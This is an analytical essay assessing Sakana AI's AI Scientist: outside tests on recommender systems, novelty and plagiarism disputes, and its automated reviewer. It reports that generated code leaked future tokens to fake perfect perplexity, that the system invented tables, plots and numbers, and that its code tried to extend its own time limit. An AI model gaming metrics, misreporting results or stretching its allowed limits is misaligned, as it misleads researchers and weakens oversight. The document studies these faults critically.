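The unfair comparisons are probably the most damaging flaw, because they are common and readers can't see them in a paper. To show that a new design is better, a researcher has to give the old one the same number of parameters, amount of computation or running time. The system had at most five runs for each idea, which the developers say made such controls difficult. The dual-scale and StyleFusion papers both have this weakness and report good results.

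The clearest example of a deceptive result comes from the NanoGPT template, where a few ideas in effect cheated by leaking information about future tokens. Researchers often measure a language model by its perplexity,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(x_t | x_<t) ),

where N is the number of tokens and each probability is the one that the network gave to the correct token after seeing only the earlier ones. Lower perplexity is better. If a change to the code lets the network see the correct token as well, it can simply copy it. The probability then approaches 1 and so does the perplexity, the best possible value, although the network has not become any better at prediction. The experiment runs without an error, and the paper can report the numbers accurately. Only someone who reads the code, or who finds the result too good to believe, will discover the problem.

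The developers say they solved the problem of the invented ablation table by changing the writing prompt, and a reader can detect such a table by comparing it with the logs. But the fix was incomplete, because the model still invented details nobody had given it, and the compression paper contained a made-up plot.

The system sometimes did not cite the most relevant papers, commonly failed to refer to its figures correctly in LaTeX, and sometimes invented the names of image files. Yamada and colleagues list invented references as another problem, but their list covers both the system with templates and the later one without them. Lu and colleagues also report that code the system wrote behaved unsafely, including by trying to extend its time limit.

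The developers tell readers to check an implementation by hand before trusting its results. They end the list by warning against taking the papers at face value, a warning Yamada and colleagues repeated in 2026.

### How far the concessions fit the abstract

The abstract wrongly says that each idea "is implemented and developed into a full paper" for less than fifteen dollars. By the developers' own figures, 326 of the 616 ideas never became papers. Many of the papers that did compile lacked sections or results. Lu and colleagues could have written that the system turned about half of its ideas into papers, at an average of about seven dollars in model fees, which would still have been a striking result.

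The larger claim of "fully automatic scientific discovery" depends on what counts as discovery. Once a user had started the program with a template, it could produce a paper without further help. The faults in its papers do not make that process less automatic. But a discovery also has to be true, and the developers say that someone must inspect the code before believing the results. By that stricter standard, the 2024 system automated the production of candidate findings and left people to confirm them. The introduction's phrase "interesting, medium-quality papers" is closer to that description.

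Sakana AI gave a milder account in its launch announcement than in the full paper. The announcement mentioned "occasional flaws" and listed wrong implementations, unfair comparisons and errors with numbers, but it omitted the leaked tokens, the invented table and the advice not to take the system's output at face value. Lu and colleagues were candid about the faults in the full paper, but they put the most important warnings near the end of a long technical document.

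The need for checking also changes the economics of using the papers as hints. Suppose that a paper costs c to generate and r to read and check, and that a share q of the papers contain an idea worth pursuing. The average cost of finding one such idea is then

(c + r) / q.

Generating a paper with Claude cost about nine dollars. If the reader's time cost fifty dollars per paper and one paper in ten contained a useful hint (both invented values), each useful hint would cost $590, of which $500 would be the reader's time. The developers measured the cost of generating a paper and showed that it was low, but they gave no figure for the reader's time or for the share of papers with a useful hint.

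## The outside testers' case: failed experiments and unreliable manuscripts

The developers' price leaves out human work, but Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, counted the hours they spent on the system and examined its output. They tested it on twelve ideas. Five ended in code that would not run, and the other seven became complete papers, most with wrong numbers or missing parts.

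The test grew out of Beel's October 2024 sabbatical visit to WING, Kan's research group in Singapore, according to the group's project page *Assessing the AI Scientist*. Baumgart, an undergraduate at Siegen, joined as a remote research assistant. The testers knew recommender systems well but were new to the AI Scientist.

### The test

The testers had the system research green recommender systems, a field that tries to reduce recommendation software's energy use. None of the three released templates covers recommender systems, so they wrote their own template. Its script trains FunkSVD, a well-known algorithm for predicting a person's ratings, on MovieLens-100k, a public set of 100,000 film ratings from one star to five.

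FunkSVD gives each user u and each film i a short list of numbers, p_u and q_i. In its basic form, it predicts the user's rating of the film by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products:

r̂_ui = Σ_f p_uf · q_if

The algorithm finds these numbers by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It takes one known rating at a time, works out how far its prediction was from the truth and shifts both lists slightly to reduce the error. The testers trained it on 80 per cent of the ratings and kept 10 per cent for validation and 10 per cent for testing. They scored the predictions by the root mean square error,

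RMSE = √( (1/N) · Σ (r_ui − r̂_ui)² ),

where r_ui is the true rating and N is the number of ratings in the test. Lower is better, and an RMSE of 1 means that a typical prediction is off by about one star. The training is light enough for an ordinary processor, and the testers used a laptop and one node of a university cluster. GPT-4o was the language model.

They supplied two seed ideas. One was to vary SGD's learning rate, the size of each correction, during training. The other was e-fold cross-validation, a recent proposal from Beel's group for evaluating a model with less computation. The system added ten ideas, and its novelty check passed all twelve, including some well-known techniques. The testers also noticed that each idea's scores from 1 to 10 had no apparent effect on what the system did afterwards.

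### Why the testers doubted the word "autonomous"

Installing the system took about five hours, and writing the template took another fifteen. Even a researcher with finished code has to adapt it to the format the harness requires.

The system therefore started from a working experiment and a research direction that people had chosen. The testers found that it reworked this material and did not devise its own methods. They concluded that it was at best an advanced research assistant that needed a lot of supervision. WING mentions weaknesses "that need much handholding from us".

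The test is consistent with the developers' claim that the program needs no help once it has started, since the program went from the template to finished papers. A new student in a laboratory also usually starts from somebody else's code and data, but can look for a second dataset, which the 2024 system could not do. All seven Siegen papers used only MovieLens-100k. The testers accepted responsibility for this, because their template contained no other dataset, and thought the system would probably have used more if they had supplied them.

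In the later template-free mode, Yamada and colleagues require the system to run its experiments successfully on at least two datasets before its second stage ends. For the workshop submissions, people on the team still picked the most promising outputs at each stage.

### The experiments that never ran

The testers recorded which ideas produced results and how much the script grew with each edit from its original 6,260 characters. The last column below is the sum of their figures for the second to fifth edits.

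| Idea | Proposed by | Outcome | Characters added by the first edit | Characters added by the next four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-fold cross-validation | Testers | Ran | 818 | 0 |
| Adaptive learning rate | Testers | Ran | 95 | 1,202 |
| Factor pruning | System | Failed | – | – |
| Dynamic factor adjustment | System | Ran | 538 | 0 |
| Green metrics | System | Ran | 168 | 417 |
| Quantised SGD | System | Ran | 1,173 | 408 |
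| Time-aware early stopping | System | Ran | 392 | 4 |
| Interaction-priority SGD | System | Failed | – | – |
| Micro-batching | System | Failed | – | – |
| Sparse-aware SGD | System | Ran | 524 | 1 |
| Cluster-aware SGD | System | Failed | – | – |
| Hybrid matrix factorisation | System | Failed | – | – |

Beel and colleagues report that five of twelve experiments failed, or 42 per cent. All five were among the system's own ideas, half of which failed, while both of the testers' seed ideas ran. The system received the error messages but often cycled through faulty versions of the same code. One idea it failed to implement was micro-batching, a standard technique that it had labelled as novel. Micro-batching means correcting the model after a small group of ratings instead of after each one.

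Twelve ideas are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. Treating them as independent trials gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 15 to 72 per cent. The result is consistent with the developers' much larger trial, in which GPT-4o failed on 67 of the 136 ideas that passed its novelty check, or 49 per cent, and Claude failed on 43 per cent. The high failure rate in the Siegen test therefore does not need to be explained by newcomers writing a poor template, or by the choice of GPT-4o, whose papers the developers ranked second to Claude's.

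### Small edits and a faulty comparison

The testers also thought the system changed its code too little. In their summary, Beel and colleagues say each iteration added 8 per cent more characters on average, but by their counts only the first edit added that much. On average, the first edit added 529 characters and the next four added 118, 83, 66 and 21, or between 0.3 and 1.9 per cent of the original script. Four of the seven scripts grew by no more than four characters after the first edit.

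The testers took this as a sign of limited adaptability, but character counts are a crude measure of that. Changing a learning rate from 0.01 to 0.02 leaves the script the same length and may be the right change for the next experiment. The system could also replace fifty lines with fifty different ones without making the script longer.

The e-fold experiment is better evidence, because there the testers looked at what the code did. In ordinary k-fold cross-validation, a researcher divides the data into k parts and trains the model k times, each time testing it on a different part. The estimated error is the average of the k results:

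error = (1/k) · (error₁ + error₂ + … + error_k)

Each extra fold requires another round of training. In e-fold cross-validation, the program sets the number of folds, e, during the run to balance the amount of computation against the reliability of the estimate.

The system planned to compare e = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code kept e at 2. The system also never ran ordinary k-fold cross-validation. The results still made e-fold look superior, which the testers call impossible because the method can only save energy. "Impossible" is slightly too strong, since two estimates from different splits of the data can differ by chance in either direction. But cross-validation only measures how good a recommender is, so a lower error would not show that e-fold had improved the recommendations.

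The developers instruct the model that it need not repeat the baseline, which may have contributed to the missing comparison. Skipping the baseline makes sense when `run_0` already contains the relevant result. Here, `run_0` came from a single split of the data, so a fair comparison required rerunning the baseline with k-fold cross-validation, as an attentive researcher would have noticed. The testers concluded that the system could not critically assess its own results.

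### The energy-saving method that used more memory

In another paper, the system claimed to have developed an energy-efficient algorithm. Beel and colleagues say the experiment improved accuracy but used more computing resources, contrary to its purpose. RMSE did improve and memory use rose, but training time fell slightly, from 116 seconds to 115.

A one-second saving is still very weak evidence. Energy is average power multiplied by time, so if the power stayed the same, the method used 1/116, or 0.9 per cent, less energy. Other programs running on the same computer can easily change a training time by that much. The paper did not discuss whether the difference was significant or the possible drawbacks of using extra memory.

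The testers also objected that the paper did not explain how a method meant to save energy could improve accuracy, when one would expect the opposite. This criticism is weaker, because a method can do both. Stopping training early, for instance, saves time and often improves predictions on new data, because the model has less opportunity to memorise the training examples. The paper should still have offered an explanation of this kind.

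### What the seven papers looked like

The papers were six to eight pages long, and six of the seven contained tables or charts. Each had only two to nine references, with a median of five. Only five of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later, and the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues appeared often. The system may not have found all 34 itself, because the testers used Sakana AI's LaTeX skeleton unchanged, and it already contains some citations.

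Every paper had a poor related-work section, often with irrelevant citations. The e-fold paper cited no existing work on e-fold cross-validation, although Semantic Scholar listed papers under that exact name, including some by the testers Beel and Baumgart.

Four papers had structural faults such as missing or misplaced figures, repeated material and unfinished sections, one of which contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Four papers contained wrong or invented numbers, including discrepancies in the experiments' settings and scores.

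None of the papers included confidence intervals or statistical tests. This is partly a side effect of the developers' instruction to report only observed results, since a system that runs each setting once has no variation to report. The instruction may prevent some false statements, but it leaves readers unable to tell a real improvement from noise.

### Six dollars and three and a half hours

The main test cost $42 in OpenAI fees, including the failed experiments and automated reviews, or $6 for each of the seven papers. Beel and colleagues give a range of $6 to $15, but the $15 is Sakana AI's estimate, which they considered realistic because their own experiments were simpler. They did not count electricity or hardware.

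They put the human work at 3.5 hours per paper. This consists of fifteen hours on the template and about ten on thinking up seed ideas, reviewing the output and refining the results, divided among seven papers. It leaves out the five hours of installation, which would raise the figure to 4.3. But a user has to write the template only once. If the same template had produced fifty papers and the other work had grown in proportion, the human time per paper would have been

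15/50 + 10/7 ≈ 1.7 hours.

The testers estimated that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours to produce a paper of similar quality, and an experienced researcher 10 to 20. On that basis, they called the system 3 to 11 times faster than a person. The comparison is rough because nobody timed a person doing the same work. The ten hours of other work come to less than an hour and a half per paper, which leaves little time to find and correct errors like the one in the e-fold script.

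The testers thought that reputable conferences would probably reject the papers. They compared the work to an unmotivated undergraduate's because a student who handed in one of the papers for a course might still pass if the instructor did not look closely at the code. They wrote that tools like the AI Scientist had little practical value for the moment, and that publishers should not yet accept manuscripts generated entirely by AI.

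Even so, they regarded the system as a significant advance, because software that could automate research had hardly existed a few years earlier. Beel still held this view in August 2025, when he called the system "both flawed and remarkable" in a post for his research group, ISG Siegen (2025). He argued against dismissing it as a gimmick.

The testers' enthusiasm rests on how much of the process ran without help, how little it cost and how convincing the papers looked. The test supports the first two points well. On the third, they said that many reviewers who assessed the papers superficially might struggle to tell them from human work, but they did not ask any reviewers to try. They proposed a competition in which reviewers would judge machine-written and human papers without knowing which was which.

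### From preprint to journal

The testers posted their preprint on 20 February 2025 and revised it two days later. They asked in the subtitle whether the system was "wishful thinking" or "an emerging reality". *SIGIR Forum*, an information retrieval publication, published the article in its June 2025 issue with a new subtitle, "Bold Claims, Mixed Results, and a Promising Future?".

The main figures stayed the same, including the five failed experiments, the 8 per cent growth in code, the reference counts and the cost. But Beel and colleagues softened the abstract's statement that the system wrongly classified "many" of its generated ideas as novel, changing "many" to "several". They also added "currently" to the comparison with an undergraduate, which fits their expectation that later systems would do better.

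### A student's replication

Later in 2025, Artur Papoyan, a student at Siegen, repeated the test on a smaller scale. He wrote *AI Scientist in Practice* for a practical course in machine learning that he credits to Beel and a colleague, so the replication was not independent of the first test. He used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, the same MovieLens data and a similar research goal.

He may also have used the Siegen template. He says that he did not write his own and describes the one he used as supplied with the AI Scientist, but it trains the same algorithm on the same data with the same 80/10/10 split. If he did reuse the Siegen template, his results are some evidence of whether the findings repeat in the same setting, but very little evidence of whether they hold elsewhere.

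Three of his eight attempts failed, or 38 per cent. Adding these to the Siegen results gives eight failures in twenty. The other five attempts produced papers:

- A paper on early stopping replaced a fixed rule for ending the training with one based on the average improvement over several rounds. It reported shorter training and lower errors.
- A paper on batch size, the number of ratings that the algorithm processes together, found little further gain beyond about fifty.
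- Two papers tried L1 regularisation, which pushes the model's numbers towards zero. One of them also tested a more elaborate variant, which did badly.
- The last paper started the training from a singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a table of numbers into factors, instead of from random numbers. It reported a notable gain in accuracy.

In *AI Scientist in Practice*, Papoyan found the papers clearly structured and easy to read, but with much the same faults the Siegen testers had found. The median paper had four references. The batch-size paper cited work on the transformer, which has no bearing on the topic. Several papers showed only the baseline chart, and their other figures were empty frames containing file names. The system did not justify its choice of settings or repeat any experiment from a different random start.

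Papoyan read every paper in full and checked that the numbers in the abstracts matched the tables, but he doesn't report checking whether the code did what the papers claimed. This matters for one of the L1 papers, which reported that L1 regularisation had reduced memory use. The baseline was written with NumPy, a Python library whose ordinary arrays take up the same space whether or not their entries are zero. Unless the system had also changed how the program stored its numbers, the saving must have come from something else.

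Each paper cost about €9 in fees, which Papoyan attributed to using an older and more expensive version of the model. Setting up the system took him about seven hours, and each run took about three. He estimated that his laptop drew 110 watts, which gives 0.33 kilowatt-hours per run, or about ten cents' worth of electricity.

Some of his comparisons with the first test need correcting. In *AI Scientist in Practice*, he gives the Siegen testers' 3.5 hours per paper as running time, although it was human labour. He also compares his system's code changes, at most 0.3 per cent per iteration, with the 8 per cent at Siegen. But 0.3 per cent of a 6,260-character script is 19 characters, too few to add a new way of starting the training, so his figure probably leaves out the first edit. If so, he should have compared it with the later edits at Siegen, which were also very small.

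Papoyan also had a better experience with the system's records. Each run saved its code and results in a separate folder, so he could compare any two versions. The Siegen testers complained that Aider's changes were often undocumented and hard to trace. Both accounts can be right, because saved copies show what the model changed but not necessarily why.

### Where the testers' findings match the developers' admissions

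The Siegen testers acknowledged that they had used one dataset, one research field, one template and a fixed pair of seed ideas. Many of their findings nevertheless match faults that the developers had already reported from three other templates:

| What the Siegen testers found | What the developers had conceded in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Five of twelve experiments failed on coding errors | Aider fails to implement a significant fraction of the ideas |
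| The e-fold script never varied the number of folds | The code may do something other than the stated idea |
| The system did not run the k-fold comparison | With few runs per idea, the system struggles to make fair comparisons |
| The papers cited few recent works and missed relevant ones | The system sometimes struggles to find and cite the most relevant papers |
| Figures were missing or misplaced | The system commonly gets references to figures wrong and sometimes invents file names |
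| Some sections were unfinished | Papers by DeepSeek Coder and Llama often lacked sections |
| Four of seven papers contained wrong or invented numbers | The system rarely invents entire results, but occasionally makes critical errors in reporting them |
| Most scripts hardly grew after the first edit | No such fault; they praised how the system revised its code after poor early results |

The agreement in the first five rows makes it unlikely that those faults came mainly from the testers' template. In the developers' later work, Yamada and colleagues also list repeated figures among the common failures.

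The developers based their praise of the system's code revisions on a paper that they had selected and Claude had written, while the testers counted every script that ran, all of them written by GPT-4o. Both accounts can be true, since the system could revise its code well in one project and barely change it in most others. The choice of model may also partly explain the unfinished sections. The testers did not run Claude on their template, so they cannot say how much better its papers would have been.

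The two accounts differ most on how often the system reports false numbers. This is partly because the developers' "rarely" refers to wholly invented results, while the testers also counted smaller discrepancies. Even so, the developers' list would not lead a reader to expect wrong or invented numbers in four of seven papers. The main results of the developers' dual-scale paper matched its logs, but comparing the Siegen papers with their logs would have caught errors in most of them.

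## Were the ideas new?

Judging whether a paper's idea is new takes knowledge of the literature. Lu and colleagues write in their abstract that the AI Scientist "generates novel research ideas", and they call several of the ideas creative. The Siegen testers found well-known methods among the ideas that the system had labelled novel. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) classed three of the ten papers that the developers had showcased as plagiarised.

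### What the novelty counts measure

In the developers' trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled 49 of its 51 diffusion ideas novel, and GPT-4o did the same for all 51 of its grokking ideas. Llama was the strictest, passing only 31 of 51 on diffusion. Adding up the three templates gives these totals:

| Model | Ideas | Labelled novel | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 154 | 146 | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 88% |
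| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 70% |
| All four | 616 | 515 | 84% |

Each model searched Semantic Scholar and then judged its own ideas, so the table reflects both how original a model's ideas were and how easily it approved them. Claude may have had more original ideas than Llama, or it may have been worse at spotting overlap with existing papers. Having each model judge the others' ideas would have helped separate these explanations, though all four could still have missed the same papers.

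The totals also count some ideas more than once. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the system often produces very similar ideas in different runs, and even with different models. The novelty check compares each idea with published papers, not with the output of other runs, so the 515 ideas labelled novel may not all be distinct. Two of the ten showcased papers, the dual-scale paper and "DualDiff", replace a single denoising network with two networks and a learned way of combining them. The developers noticed the resemblance but were impressed by how differently "DualDiff" developed the idea, with an extra term in training that encourages its two networks to specialise.

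The repetition also suggests that the models were often proposing the obvious next step from the same published work. Human researchers who read that work may already have tried that step. Lu and colleagues suggest giving the system recent papers as a source of new ideas, or letting it explore its best ones further.

### How known methods passed the check

In the Siegen test, GPT-4o labelled all twelve ideas novel. Beel and colleagues identify four of them as established. Two were micro-batching and hybrid matrix factorisation, and the other two were the seed ideas, adaptive learning rates and e-fold cross-validation. The testers knew when they supplied the seed ideas that neither was entirely new, so the two served as an unplanned control, and the system failed to recognise either one as established.

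It did not approve everything automatically, because in earlier trials it had occasionally rejected an idea. Nor was a clean sweep of twelve very unlikely. If GPT-4o passed each idea independently at its rate in the developers' trial, it would pass twelve in a row with probability

0.883¹² ≈ 0.22,

or more than one time in five.

Beel and colleagues think the system probably made these mistakes because it relied on matching keywords. Micro-batching shows how that could happen. Most textbooks call the technique "mini-batch" training, and a search could miss it as follows:

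1. The model describes the idea in its own words, as micro-batching for energy-efficient SGD.
2. It shortens this to a query, such as "micro-batching energy-efficient recommender systems".
3. Semantic Scholar returns ten papers that match those words. Papers that say "mini-batch" may rank too low to appear. Many others use the technique without mentioning it in their abstracts, because it is routine.
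4. The model reads ten abstracts about energy use or recommendation and finds none that proposes correcting the model after a small group of ratings.
5. It treats the lack of a match as evidence that the idea is new.

An expert would recognise mini-batch training from its description, whatever it was called. The technique very probably appeared many times in the language model's training data, so the model could have flagged the idea as known without any search. But the developers' prompt directs it to look for an overlapping paper, and it found none.

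Semantic Scholar listed papers under the exact term "e-fold", so a difference in names cannot explain the mistake. Either the model searched for something else, or it retrieved the papers and did not identify the overlap. Better search software would fix only the first problem.

To catch an old idea, the system has to succeed at three steps:

To catch an overlap between a proposed idea and an existing paper, the search query must use the right words, the paper must appear in the top ten results for that query, and the model must recognise the overlap from the abstract. The probability of catching the overlap is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step, given that the earlier ones succeeded.

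If each step of the check worked 80 per cent of the time (an invented figure), the check would catch 51 per cent of old ideas. The models rejected 101 ideas in the developers' trial. At that 51 per cent rate, and if the models never rejected a new idea by mistake, about 96 old ideas would remain among the 515 labelled novel. Extra rounds of searching improve the odds, but they help less if the model keeps using the same vocabulary.

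The label is also too blunt for many of the Siegen ideas. Beel and colleagues accept that some may be new within recommender systems, though many only apply an existing technique, such as pruning, to matrix factorisation. Applying a known method to a new problem can be useful if it teaches people something about the problem. Micro-batching hardly meets even that looser standard, because people routinely train recommender models this way.

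### The charge of plagiarism

Gupta and Pruthi, at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, asked thirteen experts to presume that machine-written research was plagiarised and to look for the sources. Only ten of the fifty documents the experts examined came from the AI Scientist. The other forty were research proposals from a system built by Si and colleagues, which also uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet but does not run experiments.

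The experts scored each document from 1 to 5 for similarity to earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the authors of the suspected sources about every document that had scored 4 or 5, and adjusted the scores according to their replies. The final scores were:

| Score | Meaning | Documents | Of these, source authors replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers point by point | 9 | 7 |
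| 4 | A significant part of the method combines two or three earlier works | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Decent similarity, but no exact match | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Slight similarity | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely original | 2 | 0 |

Gupta and Pruthi count a score of 4 or 5 as plagiarism. Their headline figure of 24 per cent covers only the twelve documents for which the source authors confirmed such a score. Adding the six with unconfirmed scores raises it to 36 per cent. The study won an Outstanding Paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main conference on language technology.

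Three of the ten AI Scientist papers were among the twelve confirmed cases, and the remaining nine came from the other system. That share is worrying, but with so few papers the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The developers also selected the ten papers, which may have been more original than the system's other papers or only better written.

Gupta and Pruthi recruited researchers in natural language processing, and two of them assessed all fourteen showcased documents, including the ten from the AI Scientist. But several of those ten are about diffusion models or grokking, which are separate specialities. A reviewer from another field could miss a source, or mistake a design that is common in the area for one paper's invention. Asking the source authors guards against the second mistake but not the first. The experts also had limited time for slow manual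 checks, so Gupta and Pruthi think their figures are probably a lower bound.

### Similarity, credit and the word "plagiarism"

Gupta and Pruthi wrote to source authors only about documents with an initial score of 4 or 5. The table shows that six of the documents with replies ended up at 2 or 3, which the headline figure does not show. The source authors must have persuaded Gupta and Pruthi to lower those scores, so a third of the eighteen charges that received a reply were not upheld. This reflects well on the checking, and it suggests that some of the six unconfirmed cases would not have been upheld either.

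Gupta and Pruthi trace "DualDiff", one of the AI Scientist cases, to a paper by Byeongjun Park and colleagues. The journalist Ananya covered the dispute in a 2025 feature for *Nature*. According to Beel's account of the feature, Park said that the generated work closely resembled his methods but was not identical enough to count as plagiarism. The AI Scientist's developers also rejected the charge. They argued that many of the overlaps were a matter of missing citations, of a kind common among human authors.

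Park's view seems to conflict with the report that source authors confirmed the cases. Both can be true if he agreed that the methods were similar but did not accept Gupta and Pruthi's term for that degree of similarity. Their scale measures overlap in method and does not require copied sentences or an intent to deceive, which many people associate with "plagiarism".

Debora Weber-Wulff, a plagiarism researcher in Berlin, told *Nature* that copied text is often detectable but plagiarism of ideas is almost impossible to prove. Researchers were still trying to define it in 2026. Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a commentary that weighs ways to police it and holds the scientists who use the tools responsible. That responsibility is harder to assign when no scientist wrote or checked the paper, as with most papers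 from the developers' trial.

The developers' reply about citations is reasonable, since people also overlook relevant papers, and a program that searches abstracts for twenty rounds will overlook more. But the reply addresses blame and gives little support to the claim that the ideas were new. If an earlier paper already contains the method, the idea isn't new, whether the system copied it, partly recalled it or arrived at it alone. The reply is more persuasive for papers that scored 4, because researchers often combine existing methods, and the combination may itself be new.

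Experts' judgments of novelty also seem to depend heavily on their instructions. Si and colleagues had earlier asked experts to rate their system's proposals alongside human ones, and the experts judged the system's more novel. Gupta and Pruthi used the same system with a smaller pool of candidate ideas and told their experts to look for sources, and the experts found many. Experts who don't search can only report that a proposal seems unfamiliar, while those who assume it was copied may see a source in any resemblance. Gupta and Pruthi compare the proposals only roughly with human work, so it is hard to say how much of the overlap is specific to machines.

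They also tested whether software could do the experts' job. They had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 published papers as new proposals, then tried several detectors on them, including a language model that searches Semantic Scholar much as the AI Scientist does. They tested the commercial service Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar on 36 of the papers. They judged all the detectors inadequate, even though each fake had only one source, which should have made it easier to catch than a mixture of several. This fits the Siegen result, and it means a "novel" label from such a search is very weak evidence against the experts' findings.

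### "Grokking Through Compression"

The developers' side also has a case in which the system appears to have been ahead of people. In 2024 the AI Scientist wrote a paper called "Grokking Through Compression", which links grokking to the minimum description length principle. According to this principle, the best explanation H of some data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

the length of the explanation plus the length of whatever is needed to reconstruct the data once the explanation is known. A network that has memorised sums in modular arithmetic resembles a long table of answers, while a network that has learned the rule needs only the rule. One might therefore expect a network to become simpler, in this sense, when it starts to answer unseen examples correctly.

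Later in 2024, DeMoss and colleagues posted a human-written paper, *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, which develops the same idea. They estimated a network's complexity by how far they could compress it, and found that complexity rose while the network memorised and fell as it generalised. Clune thinks the AI Scientist and the researchers reached the idea separately. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include the case in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems. Clune and Cong Lu helped write both the collection and the AI Scientist paper.

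The generated paper itself is weak. It measured description length by counting the parameters larger than a threshold ε:

C = number of parameters w with |w| > ε.

This count can change when the network's behaviour does not. Suppose that a network multiplies its input x by a matrix A and then by a matrix B. For any nonzero number c,

(B/c)(cA)x = BAx,

so one can make every entry of A larger and every entry of B smaller without affecting the output, and the number of parameters above ε may still go up or down. Researchers who study grokking also commonly use weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero throughout training. The count could fall for that reason alone. Lu and colleagues considered the idea particularly interesting but poorly executed. The count did correlate with grokking, but the system did not analyse the relationship in any depth, and it included an invented plot.

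The idea was not new in August 2024 either. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark had posted *Grokking as Compression* in October 2023, using a different measure of complexity. The model may have learned the idea from that paper or related work, and DeMoss and colleagues could have read the same literature, so the similarity need not mean that either was original. Foerster is an author of both the AI Scientist paper and the DeMoss paper, which makes the case a poor test of independent discovery, though it is not evidence that the later work borrowed anything.

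The system also had many chances to produce a match. The four grokking runs contained 204 ideas, and somebody noticed this one after the human paper appeared. To judge whether one match is impressive, we would need to know how many of the other 203 ideas led nowhere, and how often a list of 204 suggestions from graduate students would produce a match.

The case does support a smaller claim, that the system picked out a question capable researchers thought worth serious work before their paper came out. That is useful if its papers are treated as a source of hints, as the developers recommend. It is much less than Dharna and colleagues show for AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with a move that professionals at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo learned by playing, and winning or losing showed whether its inventions worked, while The AI Scientist had no comparable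 test of whether an idea was new or true.

### What would settle the matter

Beel and colleagues propose comparing machine-generated ideas with experts' proposals by acceptance rates and later citations, and they suggest blind peer review for the manuscripts. Citations would show whether an idea proved useful, but old ideas can be cited too. To test novelty directly, experts need to search the literature without knowing whether a person or a machine produced each idea.

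Such a test could draw papers at random from all those the system completed and mix them with similarly ambitious human papers on the same topics. An editor would first rewrite every method in a common format, since repetitive prose or an empty figure would reveal which papers were machine-written. Specialists in each topic would then spend a fixed time looking for the closest work published before August 2024, and its authors would judge the overlap. Neither group would know whether a person or a program had written the later paper.

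The sample would have to be far larger than ten. If the true rate of serious overlap were 30 per cent for the machine's papers and 15 per cent for the human ones, the test would need about 120 papers of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With two specialists each spending three hours searching per paper, the test would take 1,440 hours of expert time.

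Convergence has to be tested against later papers. Researchers could seal a list of the system's ideas on a known date, with an equally long list from human specialists, and check two years later which ideas had appeared in new papers. They would first have to remove ideas that were already in print, and the system's own search would not be enough to find them.

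## Can the automated reviewer's scores be trusted?

Expert tests like these take hundreds of hours, and the AI Scientist can write hundreds of papers in a week, so the developers had a language model score the papers. Lu and colleagues claim in their abstract that this automated reviewer "achieves near-human performance" and that some of the papers exceed the acceptance threshold of a top conference. The second claim depends on the first, because the developers did not send the 2024 papers to human reviewers.

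### From PDF to verdict

The reviewer consists of GPT-4o and a series of prompts. The harness gives the model the text of the paper, the NeurIPS guidelines and one example review. The developers tell the model that it is reviewing for a prestigious venue. If a paper is bad or the model is unsure, it should "give it bad scores and reject it". The review then proceeds in four steps:

1. The model fills in the form, with a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, marks and a decision to accept or reject.
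2. It rereads its review and can revise it, for up to five rounds. The prompt tells it to keep to the spirit of the original unless there are glaring issues.
3. The harness collects five such reviews of the same paper.
4. GPT-4o, now in the role of area chair, merges the five into one. The developers ask it to find consensus and respect every reviewer's opinion.

The results differ greatly depending on whether the developers use the model's own decision or accept every paper with an overall score of at least 6.

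Lu and colleagues found that the rounds of reflection and the example review each added about two percentage points of accuracy. Merging five reviews added little, though it can make the scores less variable. This is understandable, because the same model reads the same text each time, at a setting that allows little variation. If each score has variance σ² and any two scores have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of five is

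σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/5).

Averaging the scores of five independent reviewers would cut the variance to a fifth of a single reviewer's. If the scores had a correlation of 0.9 (an invented value), the variance would fall by only 8 per cent. Averaging would also not remove an error that all five reviews share.

The reviewer does not receive the code or the logs, and it can't question the authors in a rebuttal.

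### The test on 500 conference papers

The developers ran the reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and compared its verdicts with the conference's public decisions. They used these measures:

- The false positive rate is the share of papers rejected by ICLR that the reviewer accepts.
- The false negative rate is the share of papers accepted by ICLR that the reviewer rejects.
- Accuracy is the share of all papers on which the reviewer agrees with ICLR.
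- Balanced accuracy is the average of the reviewer's accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected ones. Guessing gives 0.5.
- The F1 score combines precision P, the share of the reviewer's acceptances that ICLR also accepted, with recall R, the share of ICLR's accepted papers that the reviewer accepts: F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

The human figures come from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which the organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. These figures measure how well one committee's decisions predicted the other's.

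| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Rejecting every paper | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, own decision | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, own decision | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, accepting scores of 6 or more | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

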